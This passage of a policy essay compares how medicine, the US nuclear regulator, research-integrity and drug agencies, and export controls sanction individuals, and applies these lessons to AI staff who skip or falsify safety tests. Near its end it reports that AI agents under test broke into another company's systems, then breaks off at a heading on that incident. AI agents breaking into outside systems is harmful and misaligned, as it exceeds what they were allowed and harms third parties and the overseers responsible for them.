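Doctors with five or more malpractice claims had 2.4 times the odds of going into solo practice as doctors with none. Stanford Law School's *Examining Physicians with Multiple Malpractice Claims* reports study co-author Michelle Mello's point that quality problems may be harder to detect in solo practice. In Washington State, solo practitioners made up 53% of the repeat offenders but 7% of all clinicians. Working alone may lead to worse conduct, or hospitals may push out doctors who already have bad records.

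A database of sanctioned AI staff could produce a similar result. Large laboratories would check it and reject people listed in it, and some of those people would join small companies with no safety team. The database would work better if small companies also had to check it, and if laboratories had to report people who resigned during an investigation.

### The costs of discipline

Investigations can do serious harm to doctors, including those who have done nothing wrong. In 2015, Bourne and co-authors published a survey of British doctors about complaints. According to *Doctors, suicide and mental illness*, 16.9% of those with a current or recent complaint reported moderate or severe depression, compared with 9.5% of those who had never had a complaint. The figures for anxiety were 15% and 7.3%. Only 8.3% of the 95,636 doctors invited completed the survey, and distressed doctors may have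 been more likely to reply. Depression may also lead to complaints by making it harder for a doctor to work well.

Complaints also change how doctors treat patients. More than four in five doctors in the survey who had faced a complaint said they now practised more cautiously, for example by ordering extra tests, and nearly half said they avoided some risky procedures or patients. In a separate survey of 282 physicians with recent malpractice claims, 36% ordered more tests and 22% avoided certain patients, according to *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*. Doctors call this defensive practice, and although it protects them, it can waste money and leave the sickest patients without care.

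AI researchers could become defensive too. They might run extra tests before a launch, which would often be welcome, but they might also avoid the experiments most likely to produce a dangerous result if they could be punished for it. A regulator can reduce this risk by punishing people for hiding or falsifying results, and never for finding them.

In 2014 the GMC published a review of doctors who had died while it was investigating them. The review identified 28 suicides or suspected suicides between 2005 and 2013. Many of these doctors had a mental illness or an addiction, and some had also lost their jobs or were under police investigation, so the review could not establish how many deaths the GMC's process had caused. It recommended treating doctors as innocent until proven otherwise and giving them more support.

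The GMC then took advice from Louis Appleby, a psychiatrist and expert on suicide prevention. From 2016 it used quick preliminary inquiries more often, so that fewer doctors faced a full investigation. It also began to pause cases while very ill doctors received treatment, and to give each of these doctors a single staff contact.

Employers' investigations have similar problems. *Experiences and support needs of psychiatrists under investigation* (Kongara, Tamworth and Gibbons, 2025) reports the results of a survey. Of the 287 respondents whose organizations had investigated them, 76% had not known about the concerns beforehand, 62% said the investigation had not kept to its timetable and 52% considered it unfair. Those who felt badly treated were probably more likely to respond. Still, an AI company could avoid much of this distress cheaply by telling people what they are accused of, explaining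 their rights and keeping to deadlines.

### Supervising AI researchers

Chart review works in medicine because each patient has a separate record, and a specialist can judge a few dozen records without following the doctor all day. Most mistakes harm only one patient, so a board can often correct a pattern of poor care before it harms many more people.

AI research shares only part of this. A single training run can take months and involve hundreds of people, which makes it hard to judge one person's contribution. The manager who skipped the safety test may approve only a few models a year. A monitor could therefore review every model instead of a sample, but would have to do so before launch, because one bad decision could harm a great many people.

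AI work is easier to record than medical practice, because computers log tests and code changes automatically, while a doctor has to write up each patient's visit. But a skipped test leaves no log, so the monitor would need a list of required tests and would have to check that each one had a result.

A doctor's monitor can come from another hospital in the same specialty, but qualified peers are harder to find in AI. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a safety test, and many of them work for the laboratory being checked or a competitor. The laboratory's own employees may hold shares in it, and competitors could learn its secrets. Independent evaluators avoid both problems, but they need laboratories to give them enough access. They would also need an agreed standard to judge the work against, as would Sharma's proposed licence for AI engineers.

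Supervision works best for people who were careless or poorly trained. It works less well for someone who lied, because a monitor who relies on records can miss a false one. False records should be easier to catch at an AI laboratory, because a monitor can rerun a safety test on a saved copy of the model, whereas a medical monitor can't repeat an operation. If the supervised manager did not know which tests the monitor would repeat, recording a false pass would be nearly as risky as drinking is for a doctor who faces random alcohol tests.

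## Nuclear industry bans after Davis-Besse

Most workers at US nuclear plants hold no personal licence, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can still bar them from the industry for years because their employers need an NRC licence to run a reactor. The best-known bans followed false statements about inspections at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

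### The deliberate misconduct rule

The NRC adopted its deliberate misconduct rule in 1991. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Deliberate misconduct* section, covers a plant's owner and employees. It also covers contractors, suppliers, consultants and their staff if they knowingly provide goods or services for the licensed work. It forbids them to:

- engage in deliberate misconduct that puts the plant in breach of an NRC rule, order or licence condition, or would have done so if nobody had detected it
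- deliberately give the NRC, the plant or one of its contractors information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC.

Misconduct is deliberate if the person acts intentionally and knows that the act will put the plant in breach or that it violates a company procedure, instruction, contract or policy. An engineer who knowingly ignores the plant's own test procedure therefore can't plead ignorance of the federal rule behind it.

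A person can also violate the rule by lying to their own employer. A similar rule for AI companies would cover a manager who falsely records in an internal file that a test was passed. The FRONTIER Act would not punish that manager.

The NRC holds reactor operators, who have personal licences, to a stricter standard. An NRC rulemaking notice explains that it can act against them without showing deliberate misconduct. The NRC's public list of sanctions, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*, includes an operator in Michigan who received a notice of violation, a formal reprimand, for returning to duty without completing a tour of the plant.

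A ban typically bars a person from doing, supervising or directing any activity that needs an NRC licence. The order usually also requires them to leave any nuclear job they hold and to notify the NRC when they next accept one after the ban ends. A plant that lets a barred person do licensed work risks a penalty itself, so every US plant has a reason to refuse. But a barred engineer can still work at a gas-fired power station or a reactor abroad.

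NRC staff can make a ban take effect at once if they have "adequate evidence", a standard close to probable cause. The banned person can then request a hearing before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges. At the hearing, the staff must show that the violation more likely than not occurred, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011). The losing side can appeal to the agency's commissioners.

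### False inspection claims

The water in the Davis-Besse reactor is under high pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the steel head that closes the top of the reactor. If a nozzle cracks, acidic water can leak out and corrode the head.

In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a crack that ran almost halfway around a nozzle in the reactor's head. The only visible deposit was smaller than a cubic inch and looked like popcorn, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2011). The pressure could have blown the nozzle out of the head and let the reactor's coolant escape. In August the NRC told vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which ran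 Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in April 2002.

The company had little basis for saying that its nozzles were sound. Staff could see the head only by pushing a camera on a pole through small openings, and old acid deposits hid much of the surface. During the 2000 refuelling, workers found that rust-stained deposits had flowed out of the openings. In 1996, an engineer had suggested adding access doors, but managers including David Geisen, who ran design engineering, put the work off in September 2000 for financial reasons.

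FirstEnergy's letters to the NRC in autumn 2001 made the inspections sound much more complete than they were. At trial, prosecutors compared the company's figures with its own videos.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed (out of 69) | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles the video showed to be free of suspicious deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
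| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because FirstEnergy's safety argument relied on that year's inspection. The company argued that no crack could have begun before the inspection and that a new one would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, so the reactor would be safe until late 2003. But the video could not confirm that 41 of the 69 nozzles had been sound in 1996.

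In December the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the original deadline. The inspection revealed five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than 0.4 inches thick to hold back the pressurized water. Staff discovered the cavity by chance when one of the cracked nozzles moved.

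The physical damage kept the plant shut for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, and the company agreed in January 2006 to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Together, the two penalties came to less than 6% of the cost of the shutdown.

### The ban on Geisen

In January 2006, the NRC barred Geisen for five years. It gave the same ban to two other managers, Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt, and a one-year ban to Prasoon Goyal, a design engineer, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*. In April 2005, it had already barred Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who oversaw the cleaning of the head in 2000, for five years.

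An NRC enforcement panel proposed a five-year ban for Geisen, the design engineering manager, because the events were significant and because another Davis-Besse employee had received a five-year ban for equally serious misconduct. These are reasons to punish Geisen, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous he would be in a future job.

Protection was also a weak reason for making the ban immediate, because more than four years had passed since the false statements. Two of the three judges who later heard the case remarked that the staff had had time to give Geisen a hearing first.

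He asked for a hearing in February 2006. That July, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006), the commissioners rejected a staff request to put the case on hold during his criminal prosecution. But they later postponed it to avoid conflicts between the two cases, according to a Licensing Board order in the NRC file. The ban continued in the meantime.

### Conviction and reversal

Prosecutors offered not to charge Geisen if he admitted that he had knowingly caused false statements, but he refused. In October 2007 he stood trial with Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the letters. The jury acquitted Cook but convicted Geisen on three of five counts of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it. The judge, who called it a "close case", sentenced him to three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service. Geisen could not work in the nuclear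 industry while on probation. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2010, and NRC lawyers filed its opinion in the ban case (NRC, 2010).

The Licensing Board reached the opposite result in August 2009, lifting the ban by two votes to one because the staff had not shown that Geisen knew the statements were false when he made them. The commissioners upheld that decision a year later, although they thought the evidence could also have supported the ban. Geisen had already served nearly 44 months of the 60-month ban when the Board ruled, and the probation condition still restricted him afterwards.

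This looks odd, because the jury had to be convinced beyond reasonable doubt and the Board needed only a probability above one half. Their different tests for knowledge partly explain it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if Geisen was aware of a high probability that the submissions were false and deliberately ignored it, whereas the NRC's rule requires that the person "knows". NRC lawyers argued that the jury must have found actual knowledge, according to an NRC filing, but the Board's majority held that the verdict did not bind it.

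The Board and the appeals court also treated one piece of evidence differently. According to an investigator's notes of a 2002 interview, Geisen said he had watched the inspection videos in August 2001, before the company sent any of the letters. If he had, he would have seen how little they showed. The Board's majority gave the notes no weight because they contradicted other evidence of what he was doing that month. The appeals court had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could have believed the notes, not whether they were accurate.

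The commissioners saw that the rule might be too narrow. A week after upholding the Board, they told their lawyers to review how much knowledge the agency should have to prove (Vietti-Cook, 2010, *Staff Requirements*). The definition still uses the word "knows" and has no provision for people who avoid finding out.

The case would have been much simpler under Britain's senior managers regime. Regulators would have needed to show only that Geisen did not take reasonable steps to check the claims. The appeals court noted that he had admittedly made little effort to inform himself. The regulators might well have fined him without banning him, as they did with Abarca at TSB.

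Geisen could fight for years partly because FirstEnergy had promised to pay for his lawyers unless it concluded that he had committed deliberate misconduct. He also asked the government for more than $250,000 in legal costs. The Board refused, holding that the law on reimbursing people who defeat the government did not cover this kind of hearing. An engineer whose employer won't pay for lawyers might accept a five-year ban because contesting it costs too much.

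### Many contributors to one letter

Several people contributed to the false letters. For the first one, Siemaszko wrote a draft claiming that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure, so Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Cook asked what that meant, Siemaszko said 90%. The letter FirstEnergy sent left out the percentage but claimed that the narrow gap above the head did not impede inspection.

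Everyone who contributed to a letter or reviewed it signed a cover document called a green sheet. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable with how thorough the first letter made the inspections sound, but he signed. Geisen signed for himself and for his boss, Moffitt. The signatures proved that these people had approved the letter, but not which statements each had checked or knew to be false.

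The appeals court thought the case against Geisen was perhaps strongest on a later letter, for which he had written photo captions himself. In one, he wrote that staff had verified that a pile of boric acid was not "active or wet". Geisen testified that he got this from Siemaszko, who was recalling a conversation with someone else. Geisen had earlier told investigators that it came from another engineer, who testified that Geisen had never consulted him about the captions.

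A more useful form would make each person list the facts they checked, the evidence they used and the date. Geisen would then have had to either claim he had watched the 1996 video or admit he hadn't. At an AI company, whoever signs for a test result could record which log they read, and an investigator could check that against the computer's record of who opened the file. Some staff would refuse to sign, which would be a useful warning.

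### Other bans on individuals

The NRC's public list doesn't show how many people the agency has barred over the years because, according to the NRC, a ban stays on the list only while it is in force. The best available count comes from the Geisen case, in which NRC staff submitted a list of 50 five-year bans, three of them related to Davis-Besse. Geisen's side argued that the staff's summaries reported direct evidence of intentional misconduct in 44 of the other 47, whereas the case against him was circumstantial.

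Recent bans are often shorter. In December 2024 the NRC barred David Huey, a manager at a company that uses radioactive sources to inspect metal parts, for three years. On a 2022 job in West Virginia, he had deliberately told an employee to do this work without the second qualified person the rules require (TMIA's *NRC Issues Order Prohibiting Former Manager for Pennsylvania Firm from NRC-related Activities*). In 2012 the NRC had also barred James Chaisson, a supervisor in the same line of work in Wyoming, for three years, and it issued another order against him in 2014 (NRC's *In the Matter of James Chaisson*, 2014).

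Falsified records are another common reason for sanctions. Martin Ramos faked calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. The NRC took no further action against him because his criminal conviction already carried a two-year ban. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a worker copied old radiation readings instead of entering the areas he was supposed to survey. In Montana, a member of the public found a radioactive inspection device that a company had lost. The NRC investigated and found that one man at the company had committed four deliberate violations, including giving the agency false information (NRC, 2010).

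Not every deliberate violation leads to a ban. In May 2025 the NRC gave one man only a notice of violation under the deliberate misconduct rule.

These cases resemble that of the AI manager who skipped the safety test. The NRC banned Huey for breaking a staffing rule and did not need to show that anyone had been hurt. At $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, a three-year ban would cost the AI manager $6 million. Combined with a clawback of the $4 million bonus, it would deter the violation if the chance of detection exceeded 40%.

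No published study appears to measure whether the NRC's bans deter anyone. Researchers could test this using the introduction of the rule in 1991. Licensed operators already faced personal sanctions, while most other workers did not, so if bans deter violations, deliberate violations should have fallen among the other workers relative to the operators. Researchers would need to account for changes in how hard the NRC looked for such violations, since a new rule may also lead to more investigations. They would also have to reconstruct old cases from the orders the government publishes in the *Federal Register*, because the NRC removes expired bans from its list.

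### Oppenheimer and the loss of a clearance

The government can also exclude people from nuclear work by withdrawing their security clearance, which is permission to see classified information. It can do this if it judges that a person is a risk, even if they have committed no violation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his clearance in 1954. Five years earlier he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

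A three-member panel heard the case over about four weeks and voted two to one against him. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, then voted four to one to withhold the clearance, a day before it was due to expire.

The Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the ruling to supposed flaws in his character, namely his left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and says it had nothing to do with mishandling secrets. The commission's majority denied that his views on the bomb had influenced the decision. That denial is hard to test because officials can use a finding of bad character to hide almost any motive.

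The panel had one genuine reason for concern. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known about this for years and had renewed his clearance in 1947.

The procedure lacked several basic safeguards:

- The panel studied his FBI file before the hearing, without his lawyers present.
- His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during classified testimony.
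- The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it learned to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman.
- Strauss, who had pressed for Oppenheimer's removal, then voted on the case.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against him. According to *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations.

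He kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but the sanction ended his influence over nuclear weapons policy because he could no longer see the information he needed to advise on it. A researcher who opposed a dangerous AI project could lose influence in the same way if the work required a clearance. Appealing to the courts might not help, since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outside bodies generally can't review the merits of a clearance decision.

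Geisen had much better protection once he finally got his hearing. The NRC had to specify the false statements, his lawyers could challenge its witnesses, and judges who had no part in bringing the case decided it.

A ban can also protect dissenters if it applies to managers who retaliate against them. In 2020 the NRC barred Joseph Shea, a former vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, for five years over alleged retaliation against an employee. A Licensing Board found the evidence too weak to justify enforcing the ban before a full hearing, according to Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*. An AI regulator that could impose immediate bans would need a similar way to review the evidence, because a rule meant to protect dissenters can be used against the wrong person.

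## Researchers excluded from funding and trials

Most scientists don't need a licence or a security clearance, so when the United States government wants to punish one, it usually withholds public money or permission to test new drugs on people. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) polices research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can bar a scientist from running trials of experimental drugs.

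### Losing federal money

Universities investigate most allegations, and ORI reviews their work. If ORI finds that a researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarized research, it can require supervision, exclude the person from advising health agencies and ask journals to correct or retract papers. It can also refer the case to a separate official for debarment, which cuts the person off from funding across the federal government. According to Science Editor, debarment also blocks student loans and federally backed mortgages. ORI has not imposed it on researchers who settled by promising not to seek federal funds.

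*What analyzing 30 years of US federal research misconduct sanctions revealed* (Retraction Watch, 2023) describes a study in which the most common penalty was three years of supervision or exclusion from funding, imposed in 65% of cases. Penalties were heavier for researchers who interfered with the investigation and lighter for those who admitted wrongdoing. The study found no link between penalties and race, gender or academic rank. It also found 32 papers that journals had never retracted even though the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had said they should, since ORI can penalize researchers but only journals can retract papers.

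The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) now punishes very few people. It received 446 allegations in 2025 and made two findings of misconduct, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In another 82 cases a university had found misconduct, but ORI decided that a federal finding was unwarranted or that the university's own sanctions were enough. ORI typically makes about ten findings a year. It made only three in 2021, which a spokesperson blamed partly on staffing and the pandemic, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. About 2% of scientists admit in surveys to falsifying or manipulating data at least once, so the chance of a federal sanction for doing so is probably tiny.

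The sanctions also come late. In May 2026 ORI announced a 15-year debarment of Ariel Fernández, a chemist formerly at Rice University, over allegations that had arisen 17 years earlier. ORI found that he had fabricated data in 12 papers and three grant applications, among other documents (Retraction Watch, 2026). Fernández denies misconduct and alleges that ORI revived the case because he wrote a paper supporting a laboratory origin of the coronavirus. In a 2010 settlement, Rice paid him $240,000 and waived all its claims, and he agreed to leave the following year (Retraction Watch, 2026). If ORI's findings are right, the debarment came too late to protect federal funds in the years when he was most likely to misuse them again.

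### A supervision plan, clause by clause

ORI's first finding of 2026 concerned Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma. He had relabelled data from a cell line as if they came from patients' tumour tissue, spliced together images from unrelated experiments and misstated the source of another image. The false data went into two NIH grant applications. He did not contest the sanctions, and a three-year supervision period began on 11 January 2026. The Office of Research Integrity set these terms:

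- **Approval first.** Andrade may not take part in any research funded by the Public Health Service until ORI has approved a supervision plan.
- **Two independent reviewers.** His employer must appoint at least two senior researchers who know his field and are neither his boss nor his collaborators.
- **Raw data every quarter.** The reviewers must examine the primary data that he generates or that others generate for him.
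- **Checks before publication.** They must compare his contributions to every paper, abstract, progress report and grant application with the primary data, and discuss them with him.
- **Reports every six months.** They must tell ORI which data they examined, when, and what they found.
- **A signed certificate.** With each of those documents, his employer must certify that his data come from real experiments and that the methods are accurately reported.
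- **A statement at the end.** If he never has an approved plan, he must certify that he did no research funded by the Public Health Service during the three years.
- **No advisory work.** He may not sit on the service's committees, review its grant applications or act as its consultant.

The requirement to check raw data before publication is the most useful part of the plan, because it targets what Andrade did. A reviewer who opened the original instrument files could have seen that the data came from a cell line. This makes the plan harder to cheat than the chart reviews used for doctors. But the reviewers work for Andrade's employer, which may want the grant as much as he does.

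The plan applies only to federally funded work. Andrade has worked at Cytovance Biologics, a private biotechnology company, since 2021, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026). If his research there uses no Public Health Service money, he needs no reviewers and can meet the terms by signing the statement at the end.

### The revised misconduct rule

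The Department of Health and Human Services revised the Office of Research Integrity's procedures in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the first major update since 2005 (Mohseni, 2026, *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct*). Universities must apply the new version to allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. Allegations received earlier stay under the 2005 version unless the university and the accused both choose the new one.

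A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice that goes beyond negligence. The university or ORI has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. Falsification includes leaving out results so that the research record is inaccurate. If the same rule covered AI companies, it could apply to a manager who removed a failed safety test from a report, but not to one who skipped the test and said so.

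The rule also limits appeals. Previously, an administrative law judge could hold a hearing and consider the evidence afresh. The judge now decides only whether ORI's findings are reasonable and free of serious error, based on the file that the university and ORI compiled, and neither side can add evidence. This should make cases faster, but it removes the kind of hearing that allowed Geisen to overturn his nuclear industry ban. Unlike Geisen's ban, ORI's sanctions do not take effect during the appeal.

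### Who kept publishing

Researchers disagree about how many sanctioned scientists recover, largely because they count different things. Barbara Redman and Jon Merz studied 43 senior researchers whom ORI had found guilty between 1994 and 2001. About two-thirds had lost access to federal grants and contracts, according to Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008). Of the 37 whose publication records Redman and Merz found, 19 still published at least once a year and 12 had stopped completely. Katsnelson's *Does fraud mean career death?* reports that the group's average output fell from 2.1 papers a year to 1.0.

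They could trace the jobs of 28. Of the 23 who had worked at universities, ten were still in academia and eight had moved to industry. Only seven agreed to an interview, and Redman thought those seven were probably the survivors. Several people would have liked to appeal but couldn't afford to.

*Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (Stern, Casadevall and colleagues, 2014) found a steeper fall. Of 44 faculty members who had published in the three years before ORI's report on them, 24 published nothing in the three years after it. That search relied partly on institution names, so it could have missed researchers who moved. A second search without this problem covered 35 researchers, whose output typically fell by 92%. NIH funding for sanctioned researchers fell from $23.2 million in the five years before the reports to $6.8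 million in the five years after. Funding had begun to fall before ORI published anything, so the sanction cannot explain the whole drop.

*Life After Research Misconduct* (Galbraith, 2017) covered the largest group of sanctioned researchers, 284, and used the loosest test, which counted any sign of later research, such as a single publication or a federal grant. It found such signs for 134 people, or 47%. Seventeen of the 284 later won $101 million from NIH for new projects, according to The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million*. That averages about $6 million each.

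This does not show that funding bans fail. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch (2017) pointed out that ORI's parent department had debarred only 152 of the 284, and that Galbraith does not say whether any of the 17 were among them. Even if some were, most bans last only a few years, after which people may apply for grants again.

A newer study suggests that exposure can end careers without an official ban. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) examined 14,579 researchers whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. To account for ordinary departures, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the researchers with retractions to similar scientists without any, and those with retractions left earlier. Junior researchers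 and those whose retractions attracted more attention were especially likely to leave. About a quarter of the retractions were for honest mistakes, and the study counted every co-author, so this informal punishment can also fall on people who did nothing wrong.

These studies track researchers' careers but don't measure whether they reoffend. The number of findings ORI makes varies from year to year, which offers a way to measure both. A researcher whose case came up in 2021 or 2025 was more likely to avoid a federal finding, perhaps only because the office was short of staff. Comparing these researchers with similar ones from years with more findings would help to show how a federal finding affects careers and reoffending, beyond the effect of whatever the university has already done.

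### Misconduct at the next university

Some researchers reoffend, and secrecy makes it easier. In 2007 Ricky Malhotra, a researcher at the University of Michigan, confessed to fabricating data. He then moved to the University of Chicago and fabricated more. Undark's *Repeat Offenders* (2018) reports that his former supervisor at Michigan knew about the confession but had been told to give prospective employers only the dates of his employment. Malhotra made up more than 70 experiments across the two universities. ORI announced its finding nine years after he left Michigan.

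A warning does not always stop another university from hiring a researcher. The University of Illinois and a departing researcher agreed on a statement disclosing that the university had substantiated some serious allegations against him, and a dean read it to anyone who asked. One university heard the statement, hired him with tenure without asking for the full report, and later dismissed him for the same behaviour.

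The revised rule lifts its limits on disclosing the researcher's identity once a university has made a final finding. ORI may also notify the researcher's current employer, but only if the rule covers that employer, which generally means that it applies for or receives Public Health Service funds. The rule does not authorize ORI to warn a private company that it doesn't cover.

### Clinical investigators and the FDA

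The FDA has power over privately funded research because a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval. It can disqualify a clinical investigator, the person who runs a trial at a given site, for repeatedly or deliberately breaking the trial rules or submitting false information to the agency or the company sponsoring the trial. Because repeated violations are enough, the FDA can act against a persistently careless investigator without proving intent.

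The FDA first sends the investigator a notice and invites an explanation. If the agency rejects the explanation, the investigator can ask for a hearing. A disqualified investigator may no longer receive experimental drugs, devices or other test products that the FDA regulates. The agency also re-examines the investigator's data and can refuse to count them towards approval, which gives sponsors a strong financial reason to choose investigators carefully. The exclusion has no fixed term, but the FDA can reinstate someone who gives adequate assurances about future conduct.

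Debarment is a separate and harsher sanction, which Congress created in 1992 after a bribery scandal over generic drugs. A person convicted of a federal felony connected with developing or approving a drug is permanently debarred. They may not provide services "in any capacity" to a company that has an approved drug or a pending application. Each applicant must certify that it used no debarred person, and a company that knowingly used one faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

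An AI regulator could copy this only if developers needed its approval for something. Suppose a frontier developer needed permission to release a model, and the regulator refused to accept safety results from anyone it had disqualified. The developer would then have to repeat a disqualified manager's tests, and would probably stop employing the manager to run tests, regardless of who funded the research.

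### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Investigators in Guangdong province reported that he had raised the money himself and evaded supervision, and a court found that his team had forged ethics documents.

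The court convicted him of illegal medical practice in December 2019, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Chinese authorities also banned the team for life from providing assisted reproduction services, applying for state research funds and seeking permission to work with Chinese human genetic material.

After his release in April 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, and publicly asked for donations. Hong Kong granted him a visa for skilled workers in February 2023, then revoked it within hours of his announcement. The visa application form had not asked about criminal convictions, and the government promptly added the question. Later that year, a private university in Wuhan hired him to lead an institute of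 genetic medicine.

In 2023, He Jiankui proposed editing mouse embryos, and then human embryos that could not develop into a baby, to introduce a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease. In 2024, he told the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* that he had resumed research on discarded human embryos and would obey the rules.

In 2026, He Jiankui's lifetime ban was in its seventh year, and no further births from his work are publicly known. The ban probably contributed, because Chinese fertility clinics need government approval and a clinic that let him implant an embryo would risk its business. But nobody can separate the ban's effect from other causes. He spent part of that time in prison, no hospital could plausibly claim not to know who he was, and a 2021 change to Chinese criminal law means that anyone who implants an edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years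 in the worst cases.

The ban still allowed the laboratory work that would come before another attempt. This may be sensible, since research on muscular dystrophy could help patients and experiments on discarded embryos create no child. But it also lets him keep improving the technique until somebody else is willing to use it. The ban on state funds did little to prevent this, because he had not needed them for the original experiment either.

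A ban on one scientist also does not stop others from doing similar work. In October 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $30 million for research on editing embryos. The main obstacle to a US trial is a clause in the federal budget that forbids the FDA to consider one. The clause applies to every scientist, regardless of past conduct, so it also prevents others from taking a banned scientist's place, at least inside the country.

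### Where private money pays

Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI research, so a ban on federal grants would neither deter a manager from skipping a safety test nor keep one who did from working on AI. Eight of the academics in Redman and Merz's study got around such bans by moving to industry, where researchers at private AI laboratories already work.

Debarment could matter somewhat more than a grant ban, because AI companies sell to the government. Companies bidding for federal contracts generally have to disclose whether any senior managers are debarred, and contracting officers can take the answer into account. A company that values its government business might move a debarred executive to a less senior role. This gives the sanction some force against executives, but very little against research engineers.

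### Trade bans and computing power

A regulator could withhold computing power or access to advanced models instead of funding. Training a frontier model takes so many specialized chips that only a few companies can supply them, and those companies could check each customer against a list of sanctioned researchers. The United States already restricts exports to listed people and organizations in a similar way.

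The Commerce Department keeps a Denied Persons List of people and companies that have lost their export privileges, usually for breaking export law. Those listed may not take part in any transaction involving goods, software or technology exported from the United States and subject to its export rules. Anyone who knowingly supplies such items to a listed person abroad breaks the law. Exporters therefore screen their customers, so the government does not have to watch every sale. The department can deny privileges for up to ten years after a conviction for certain crimes, and many entries on the list give a federal prison as the person's address.

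The sanction can halt a company's business. In April 2018 the department imposed a seven-year denial order on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that depended on American chips, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations. The company had promised to punish employees involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, but had paid 35 of them their full bonuses and misled the department about it. ZTE got the order lifted in July by paying $1 billion, placing another $400 million in escrow and replacing its board.

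An individual engineer is much harder to cut off than ZTE was. The export list does not generally stop a listed person in the United States from buying a computer for use at home. It also may not cover renting one remotely, because the department advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is generally not an export, although the software and data exchanged can be. A ban on computing power would have to cover domestic and remote use explicitly.

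The ban would also have to apply inside companies. Engineers at a laboratory log in to a cluster that their employer controls, so the cloud supplier may see only the company's name. The regulator would have to order the laboratory to cancel a banned engineer's access, and check that colleagues did not run jobs on the engineer's behalf. The ban would then work through the employer, much as the NRC's bans do, but the laboratory would have no licence to lose for ignoring it.

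Even a perfectly enforced ban would not constrain the manager in the running example, because skipping a test uses no computing power and approving a launch takes only a signature. The sanction is much better suited to someone who starts a forbidden training run than to someone who hides a result.

A ban on using AI models at all would be easier to evade and harder to justify. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it without an account. The ban would also exclude the person from much ordinary work. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media because it blocked far more lawful speech than the state's purpose required. A court might be more willing to uphold an order that removed only an engineer's power to start large training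 runs or change safety settings.

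## The tools applied to a frontier AI laboratory

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, but the company did not understand them until July. Public accounts do not suggest that anyone deliberately broke a safety rule, so the incident is a useful test of when an individual should be considered at fault.

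### The OpenAI incident

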